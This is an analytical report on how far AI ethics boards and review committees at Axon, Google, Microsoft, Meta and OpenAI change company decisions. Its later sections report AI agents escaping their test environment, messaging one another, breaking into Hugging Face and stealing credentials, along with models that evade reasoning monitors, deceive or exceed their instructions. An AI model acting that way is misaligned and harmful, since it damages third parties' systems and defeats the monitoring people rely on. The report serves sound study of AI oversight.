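Members of these boards could penalise the company for ignoring them only by criticising it publicly or resigning. Resigning is the stronger protest, but a member can do it only once. Members of Axon's board valued seeing what police suppliers were thinking of producing, because they could warn lawmakers and the public about it. By resigning, they lost that access and left the company with fewer internal critics. Threatening to resign is therefore more useful than resigning, provided that management believes the threat.

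Management will take a threat to resign seriously if losing the members would hurt the company more than following their advice. That is most likely when a company has a controversial product and needs respected people to vouch for it. DeepMind Health was in that position in 2017, when it was asking hospitals to trust a company owned by Google with patient records. Its panel told the company that all its efforts would fail if it lost the public's trust. A company has less to fear from a resignation if it has already won its customers or if the public has never heard of its board.

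Part-time advisers can also resign more easily than employees. An Axon adviser who attended both regular meetings earned $15,000 a year, which someone with another job could afford to lose. An employee who resigns gives up a salary, and Turner was still unemployed when the essay appeared. But an adviser who attends two meetings a year sees much less of the company than an employee does, and so may learn later of a reason to resign.

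Who leaves also matters. Turner tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign over the Pentagon deal. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner believed losing him would be a disaster for the company. Dean stayed. Because the deal contained no binding restrictions, Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat. The lack of restrictions is weak evidence for this, since Google could have refused to give way even if Dean had threatened to resign.

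Turner argues that people who stay after a company crosses their clearest red line make their next threat less believable. Those who stay usually reply that they can do more good inside, but this is hard to credit without an example of what they have achieved. Turner resigned on 9 June 2026, after Google had signed the deal, so the resignation could not prevent it. Turner concludes that society can't rely on individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that companies can't quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

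### The advice nobody hears about

These cases probably make advisory boards look less effective than they are, because the press covers resignations but seldom a board's private influence. Axon's members, for example, said in their public resignation letter that the board had got the social media tool withdrawn.

Suppose advisory boards give companies 100 pieces of important advice, and the companies follow 60 and reject 40. If outsiders hear about one in 20 of the pieces that were followed and half of those that were rejected, they will know of three that were followed and 20 that were rejected. They would conclude that companies follow advice 13 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

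Biases also run in the other direction, since board members like to think they mattered, and much of the advice companies follow requires little change from them.

These problems affect the DeepMind Health panel's reports less than the other evidence. The panel published them on a schedule, not in response to a scandal, and its members were free to criticise the company that paid for the work. They found that the company improved its procedures when pressed but still hadn't explained its business model or its relationship with Google clearly enough. The panel's third report might have shown whether DeepMind would answer those harder questions, but Google took over the division first.

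## Do review committees under management change decisions? Microsoft, Google, IBM and Meta

Employees on an internal review committee are closer to the work than part-time advisers and can ask for changes during design. But they answer to the same executives as the teams they review. Microsoft, Google and IBM have all described cases in which their committees turned down business. Meta's record has come out mostly through leaks and a lawsuit.

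### Refusals at Google, Microsoft and IBM

Several of these decisions first became public in Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021).

| Committee | Members | What it considered | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's "Lemonaid" committee | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | A financial firm's request for AI to judge borrowers | Refused, and stopped taking such work |
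| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen top executives and engineers | New services that infer emotions | Held them back |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering | Software that imitates a voice from a short sample | Approved it with restrictions, after more than two years |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | About 20 department leaders | A client's request for face recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings | Refused |

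The credit case is the most impressive. Google Cloud wanted a share of the market for AI credit scoring, which it expected to be worth billions of dollars a year. In October 2020 the committee voted unanimously against the deal, because a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination. It had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, so it ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until research on bias had advanced enough. Tracy Pizzo Frey, a member of the committee, and her counterpart in sales had both wanted a general ruling. Such a rule saves sales staff from pursuing deals that the committee would reject, so those deals never appear in a count of refusals.

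Microsoft's voice software could help people with impaired speech but also produce political deepfakes. The company released it on condition that someone verifies the consent of the person whose voice it copies and that a trained team approves each purchase. IBM's review board decided that manual checks for fevers would be adequate and intrude less on privacy.

These decisions lost the companies possible revenue, or at least time, so they are better evidence of influence than an easy fix would be. But Reuters learned of them from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had reason to pick flattering examples. The committees also mostly turned down future business and gave up little that the companies already had. For example, a second Google Cloud committee blocked a plan to add 13 expressions, including embarrassment and contentment, to a tool that labels facial expressions. The existing version,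 released in 2015 to recognise joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, was still only under review.

Top executives sat on Google's council, so its refusals were largely management's own decisions, which is probably why the company kept to them. We can't tell from these refusals whether a committee could have stopped those executives from doing something they wanted to do.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

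Microsoft has published a good deal about its review process. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, traces it to 2017, when a working group of Aether, an internal AI committee, proposed that special reviewers examine sensitive applications before deployment. The reviewers would offer guidance and "potential gating", meaning they might hold an application back. The company's Office of Responsible AI now runs the programme.

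According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one case, a law enforcement agency's request for face recognition, through three stages:

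1. Identification. An employee submitted three proposed uses through a central tool: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The tool sends each case to a "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who knows the company's policies.
2. Assessment. The champ gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looks for a precedent. If there isn't one, or the case needs more expertise, it goes to the Sensitive Uses working group. All three police uses went there.
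3. Mitigation. The group refused to support the traffic stops, because nobody could yet contain the harm that a mistaken match might do. It allowed a trial inside the prison, provided that people stayed in control, the customer trained its staff, and the customer came back to Microsoft before going any further.

The senior leadership team makes the final decision on novel, high-impact cases. So although the working group can refuse a police request, it cannot stop a project that the company's leaders want.

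Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft claimed in 2023 to have declined to build certain applications. One was live face recognition for a Californian police department, which may well be the traffic-stop case again. Outsiders who count the refusals in Microsoft's publications could easily count one twice.

Between 2019 and early 2024, the programme received more than 900 submissions, 300 of them in 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at over 1,900, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 percent of these involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent were custom systems for particular customers. Company experts also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features over the same period. Employees evidently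 use the process, but these figures don't measure how often the reviewers said no.

The published cases suggest that review usually leads to changes in the product. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the review of Copilot Voice, a talking assistant that might have learned to mimic real people. The product team added a filter that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices offered. Another product, Smart Impression, drafts the summary section of a radiology report. It is off by default, and a draft can't enter a patient's record until a radiologist signs it off. In 2026, reviewers examined Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission.

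These changes probably made the products safer. A sensible team would have made some of them without a committee, since few hospitals would buy software that put unchecked text into medical records. Microsoft's case studies mostly describe the finished products, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers added.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

The Sensitive Uses process starts when an employee reports a project, so it can miss what a customer does with a service Microsoft has already sold. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said that internal and outside reviews found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

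Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. The company cut off the unit's access to certain storage and AI services.

Microsoft's internal review might have missed this for a fairly innocent reason. The company says it doesn't look at customers' data, and a storage contract doesn't resemble an AI project that somebody would think to report. But Smith also said the inquiry had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. A review committee with access to those records could have found the same evidence. Employees had protested against Israeli military contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed some of them, yet nobody in the company seems to have had both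 the authority and a reason to look for it.

Reviewers at a company that rents out computing power would therefore need the right to reopen contracts, as well as to review sales beforehand. Employees who ask them to reopen a contract would also need protection.

### Google's research review and AI Principles

In November 2020, a month after its committee refused the credit deal, Google used another internal review against Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. Google requires its scientists to get approval before they publish. Gebru had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from training data. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru in a last-minute video meeting to withdraw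 the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper was submitted only a day before the deadline and ignored recent work on reducing the problems it described. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice. The paper passed independent peer review and appeared at a conference in March 2021.

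Dean's criticisms might have justified revisions, but they don't explain why Google wanted its name removed. Reuters reported that December that Google had added a check on papers about "sensitive topics" during the year, and that managers had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. This kind of review has real power over what scientists publish. In Gebru's case, Google used that power against a critic of a technology it was selling. A committee's influence is therefore good only if its members are free to use it against the company's interests.

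Management can also change the outcome of reviews without overriding any findings, by rewriting the standards that reviewers apply. In February 2025, Google's new AI Principles dropped the 2018 list of applications that the company would not pursue, which had included weapons. A reviewer who objected to a weapons project in 2024 could have cited that list. After the change, the same reviewer would have to argue that the project's risks were too great given its benefits, and a manager could disagree.

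### The closing of ethics teams

Several companies have closed the teams that did this kind of work. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In early 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and its Responsible AI team in 2023, moving many of the staff to product groups. In early 2024, WIRED reported that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team and that the team's founder, Jen Gennai, had left her post. Gennai was among those who had explained Google's refusals to Reuters three years earlier.

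Ethical review can continue after a company closes an ethics team. Submissions to Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme kept rising after the 2023 layoffs. Moving ethicists into product groups could in principle involve them sooner, but an ethicist who reports to the head of a product will find it harder to recommend against releasing it.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved more than 200 pages of rules on what its chatbots could say. Reuters' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* revealed in August 2025 that the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

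Three departments and an ethicist had approved rules that the company disowned as soon as a journalist read them out, though the reviewers may have overlooked a few bad examples in a very long document.

Other evidence suggests that some of Meta's safety staff did object to its chatbots but were overruled. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) draws on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had resisted, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

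Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking, and the filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg. The documents show him agreeing with the safety staff on some points. According to one message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that February, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed". If the messages are accurate, safety staff influenced the rules on the worst cases, but the chief executive overrode them on parental controls.

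### Automated reviews

Meta has also changed how it reviews new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Under the old process, human assessors had to approve an update before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team wants their opinion.

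Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits them. IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* adds that issues flagged by the system go to human reviewers. But the documents show that Meta was considering automation for sensitive subjects too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

There is a reasonable case for automating some of this work. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, thinks it could cut duplicated effort, though she wants people to check the results. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded reviewer ends up approving things without understanding them. A reviewer with fewer routine cases might therefore do better on the hard ones.

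The result depends on which changes people still review. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them dangerous, and people review 100. If all 20 are among the 100, each can get more attention than before. If the questionnaire and the product teams pick out only half of them, 10 dangerous changes will go out without human review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Those teams have little reason to ask for a slower review.

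Meta also reduced the number of reviewers. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports the cuts that October, when the chief privacy officer, Michel Protti, told staff that automation was giving more accurate results. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes his memo, which concluded that "we don't need as many roles in some areas". Meta therefore used at least some of the time saved on routine cases to cut staff rather than to review difficult cases more closely.

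### What ethics staff told researchers

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Much of the responsible AI work they heard about was a reaction to bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Many interviewees did this work on top of another job, and it counted for little in their employers' performance measures.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found three main obstacles: launch dates took priority over ethical concerns, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies use to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

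The samples are small, and product managers might have described the same disputes differently. Both studies also predate AI agents and most of the events at Meta. Frimpong's 2026 study found similar pressure to deploy, so the problem seems to persist.

### The conditions for influence

In these cases, internal committees had more influence when they got involved early, had a senior sponsor, could point to a legal risk and asked for changes that cost the company little. These conditions often occurred together, so a handful of cases can't show how much each one matters.

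Involving a review committee early helps because nobody has yet spent much on the project. Google's committee voted on the credit deal before engineers had built anything for the client. Under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, teams must assess a system's impact while defining the product and get any required approvals before development starts. At Meta, by contrast, staff were still arguing over romantic chatbots during the months when the company released them.

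A senior sponsor can make other managers listen to a committee. Smith and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council that oversees the company's responsible AI work, and the panel on voice imitation consulted Smith directly. But a committee whose authority comes from an executive can't use it against that executive. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the company's approach to sexualised AI companions was unwise. He was about as senior as a sponsor could be, but his seniority apparently made little difference because Zuckerberg disagreed.

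The law gives reviewers an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Current and former Meta employees told Allyn and Bond that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to review its products for privacy. When Meta automated its reviews, it left its Irish headquarters in charge of decisions about products and data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for platforms.

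The size of the legal risk also matters. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. Meta takes in more than that in a day. The penalty was for misleading young people about the risks of Meta's social media platforms, not its chatbots. The lawsuit may still have affected the chatbots, since Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions in January 2026, shortly before the trial, but by then the company was also under pressure from Congress and the press.

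Whether a committee can stop a project may depend mostly on how much money the company would lose. IBM's board turned down one client's face recognition project, and six months later the company announced that it was leaving the face recognition business. Microsoft removed tools that inferred sensitive attributes from faces, as its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains, but it kept selling face recognition to approved customers. None of the refusals that Reuters and Microsoft described stopped a product on which the company depended. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for the good of society reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" A reviewer inside one company has no good answer to the concern about competitors, because it has no power over them.

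## Do bodies that can stop a release use that power? OpenAI from 2022 to 2026

Committees that reported to management at Microsoft, Google and Meta had little power over their chief executives. Since 2022, OpenAI has tried stronger arrangements: a safety board that was supposed to approve new models, a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, and a committee of directors that can halt a release. Outsiders know more about these bodies than about most company committees because several people who had served on them or dealt with them testified when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in 2026.

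### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, its joint safety board with OpenAI, when it tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, may have bypassed the board too. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a video deposition in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her testimony supports the account in Keach Hagey's book, in which OpenAI's lawyer denied having given that clearance.

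The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The news site Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer about this. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. He said that, if it was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right regardless of his fee, because a chief executive who can skip the review when he expects a model to pass is deciding for himself whether it is safe.

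Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Altman rejected this account, telling the court that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, though he agreed that trust had broken down, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict. No court has therefore decided whether Altman misled Murati or the directors.

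The witnesses against Altman weren't neutral. Murati now runs another AI company, and McCauley left the board when he came back. But both testified under oath, about different dealings with him, that they had been unable to rely on what he told them. In India and with GPT-4 Turbo, the Deployment Safety Board seems to have lost its chance to stop the release before its review began.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

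On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used the strongest power they had and dismissed Altman. Helen Toner testified that there was no single cause, citing "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the directors, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

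Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever himself signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and told the court he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

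The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without him, because they needed engineers to stay and investors to keep funding it. Staff also stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. Josh Achiam, a long-serving employee, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million.

Dismissing a chief executive puts everybody's job at risk, while delaying one model by a month mostly costs the company some revenue. A committee with a narrower power, such as delaying a release, may therefore be able to use it more often. The staff revolt of 2023 is poor evidence that staff would revolt over a delay.

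An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Altman's defenders can fairly say that the directors weren't trying to block a dangerous product. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because directors who don't test models themselves have to rely on what executives tell them about the tests. Toner had already caught Altman overstating what the Deployment Safety Board had approved.

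The reversal also changed who would oversee OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company until late 2024, told the court she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She left after the company decided to dissolve her team, which had studied the risks of more advanced AI.

### What the Safety and Security Committee may do

OpenAI's directors set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first it could only advise them, and its membership was hardly independent. OpenAI's announcement listed four directors, including Altman, and five technical and policy staff, so six of the nine members worked for the company.

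Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee reviewed the company's safeguards for 90 days and then recommended that the committee itself become an independent committee of the board. OpenAI agreed, and from September 2024 the members were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and three other outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

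Until then, the board could have taken back the committee's powers without asking anyone. That changed when OpenAI wanted to turn its operating business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan, but in October 2025 both agreed not to in return for commitments from OpenAI. The table lists those that concern the committee, with quotations from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

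| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What remains unclear or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The committee keeps the job of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" involved in developing and deploying models | How OpenAI interprets "safety and security" |
| Approval | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area | The contract isn't public |
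| Stopping a release | The committee can demand that the company reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | Whether halting a "release" covers use inside the company |
| Thresholds | It can do so even where the company's risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release" | Nothing obliges the committee to explain its decisions publicly |
| Motive | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests | Outsiders can't easily tell what directors had in mind |
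| Information | The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and gets the safety information its directors get | The directors depend on management for much of it |
| Resources | The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board |

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same powers and calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety.

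This is a real power to stop releases, because management can't override it by pointing out that a model passed the company's own tests. The duty to ignore stockholders' interests also avoids the problem with Fan and Nguyen's proposal, under which a safety committee would study risks to the corporation.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. The bigger change is that someone outside OpenAI can now enforce that authority. California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. One weakness is that the relevant paragraph requires OpenAI to notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, but not to get the state's consent. The state would presumably answer that the same paragraph says the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt a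 release.

### How a release decision runs now

A major release goes through three stages, as far as outsiders can reconstruct them:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal review committee, assesses the model under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It judges which danger thresholds the model has crossed and recommends safeguards.
2. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
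3. The company's leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the tests. The committee can ask for more information, demand further safeguards, or delay or halt the release.

The committee gets to decide late in the process, when the company probably has a launch date and a delay would do the most harm. It also hears about the model from the people who want to release it. OpenAI last revised its written framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and the framework doesn't mention the committee's power to demand safeguards or stop a deployment. An employee who read only the framework might think that the chief executive had the last word.

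### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter refused to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, but six months later he had to answer in court. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He also said management had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

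Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that an AI company's review body uses its power to stop a release. OpenAI's lawyers called him as a witness, and he also said that in his experience the company hadn't put profit ahead of safety, which helped its case. But he was under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which has little reason to favor OpenAI, accepts his testimony and rates the company compliant on this commitment.

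It is hard to know how much the delays mattered, because in the testimony quoted Kolter didn't identify the models or say how long they were delayed or what changed in the meantime. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for new safeguards would both count as a delay. The lack of pushback could mean that managers defer to the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays that managers find acceptable.

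The informal delays may be the more useful part of the testimony. If a launch waits until the committee has the data it wants, staff have a good reason to send the data early. Kolter's committee apparently doesn't approve by default when it lacks information, unlike the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company had been measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Around 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials, copied private code and got administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found the main driver was a research model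 the company used only internally.

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem long before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warn executives that OpenAI isn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests |
| May | Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart start exchanging messages; a team notices but doesn't grasp the significance |
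| Late May | OpenAI sees models getting out of their test environment and lets the evaluation continue |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

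The late May entry comes from OpenAI's report, as described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening paragraphs of the New York Times article that reported the two employees' warning. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warning.

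Some of these decisions look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. The agents were being tested for hacking skills, so suspicious behaviour was partly what the testers wanted to see, and OpenAI says the models were trying to complete their evaluations. That doesn't excuse the missing monitoring, and the company acknowledged that its system for watching the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It later replayed the episode with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

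Not For Private Gain found no public information about whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was told of the earlier escapes or had any part in the decisions to continue. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

The conclusion to draw about stop power depends on what the committee knew and did. If nobody told it about the tests, it had authority but no chance to use it, and the remedy is a duty to report incidents to it. If it knew and let the tests go on, its members misjudged the danger or didn't want to interfere, and more information wouldn't have helped. If it asked for changes and staff failed to make them, it lacked authority over the people doing the work.

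A made-up example suggests why the flow of information deserves attention first. Suppose staff notice 80 percent of serious problems and pass half of those to the committee, which acts on 90 percent of what it hears. The committee then acts on 36 percent of all serious problems (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). That figure would rise only to 40 percent if the committee acted on everything it heard, but to 72 percent if staff passed on everything they noticed.

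As worded, the committee's right to halt releases didn't obviously apply to the incident, because the model that did most of the damage had not been released. The approval right is broader, since the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and a hacking test on an unreleased model is surely a matter of safety and security. But part-time directors can't approve every test. Unless someone decides in advance which tests need their approval, the engineers will decide case by case, as they did on 27 June.

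### Dismissals among the safety staff

A committee with no investigators of its own depends on employees to bring it bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

The company reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes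 a letter about the case in which twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

Companies do need to protect secrets, particularly about security flaws, and outsiders can't judge what the messages contained. Even if OpenAI was in the right, other employees may conclude that talking about safety problems is risky. The committee could make that less likely by giving staff a confidential way to reach it, since they can talk to the company's own overseers without leaking anything.

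The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does the testing and assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the team has shrunk, the Safety Advisory Group and the committee will both have less information.

### The Astra models

OpenAI did hold models back in the months after the break-in. In early August it said Astra, its next flagship model, was so good at cyberattacks that the company would slow work on it until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown and that it could be the first time a frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risks.

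The pause was fairly short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, on 3 September. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework was supposed to specify safeguards for such models before one existed, but that OpenAI was working them out as it went along. This makes the committee's job harder, because its members can't compare a model with a standard the company is still writing.

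OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch describes stronger protections, including tests that a model must pass before employees may use it. It reports that Astra respected security boundaries better than the previous model, but that its reasoning had become harder to monitor and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. After the Hugging Face incident, a committee might have had strong views about releasing a model that was harder to monitor. The overview doesn't mention the committee, so readers can't tell whether it objected, attached conditions or agreed.

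Later that month OpenAI went further and cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quotation in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

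The decision was expensive compared with the other cases in this report. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits the company but thinks no private company should be making such decisions, partly because competitors may not show the same restraint and partly because OpenAI's tests don't settle whether a model is safe to release. Britain's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models.

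The cancellation should not count as a success for the committee, because Jackson describes it as OpenAI's decision and doesn't mention the committee. Management may have cancelled the model on its own judgement, because it expected the committee to refuse, or because another incident so soon after July would have been ruinous. Only the second reason would be evidence that the power to stop a release works, and in that case there would be no formal request for a delay.

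### Staff and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain mainly objects that the committee lacks the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

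These judgements come from critics. The five people who wrote the report work for Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. Their argument also relies partly on the absence of announcements, and OpenAI could have lent employees to the committee without saying so publicly. They do give the company credit where they think it deserves it, and the test they apply isn't new. One of them, Nathan Calvin, told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, especially if it could hire staff.

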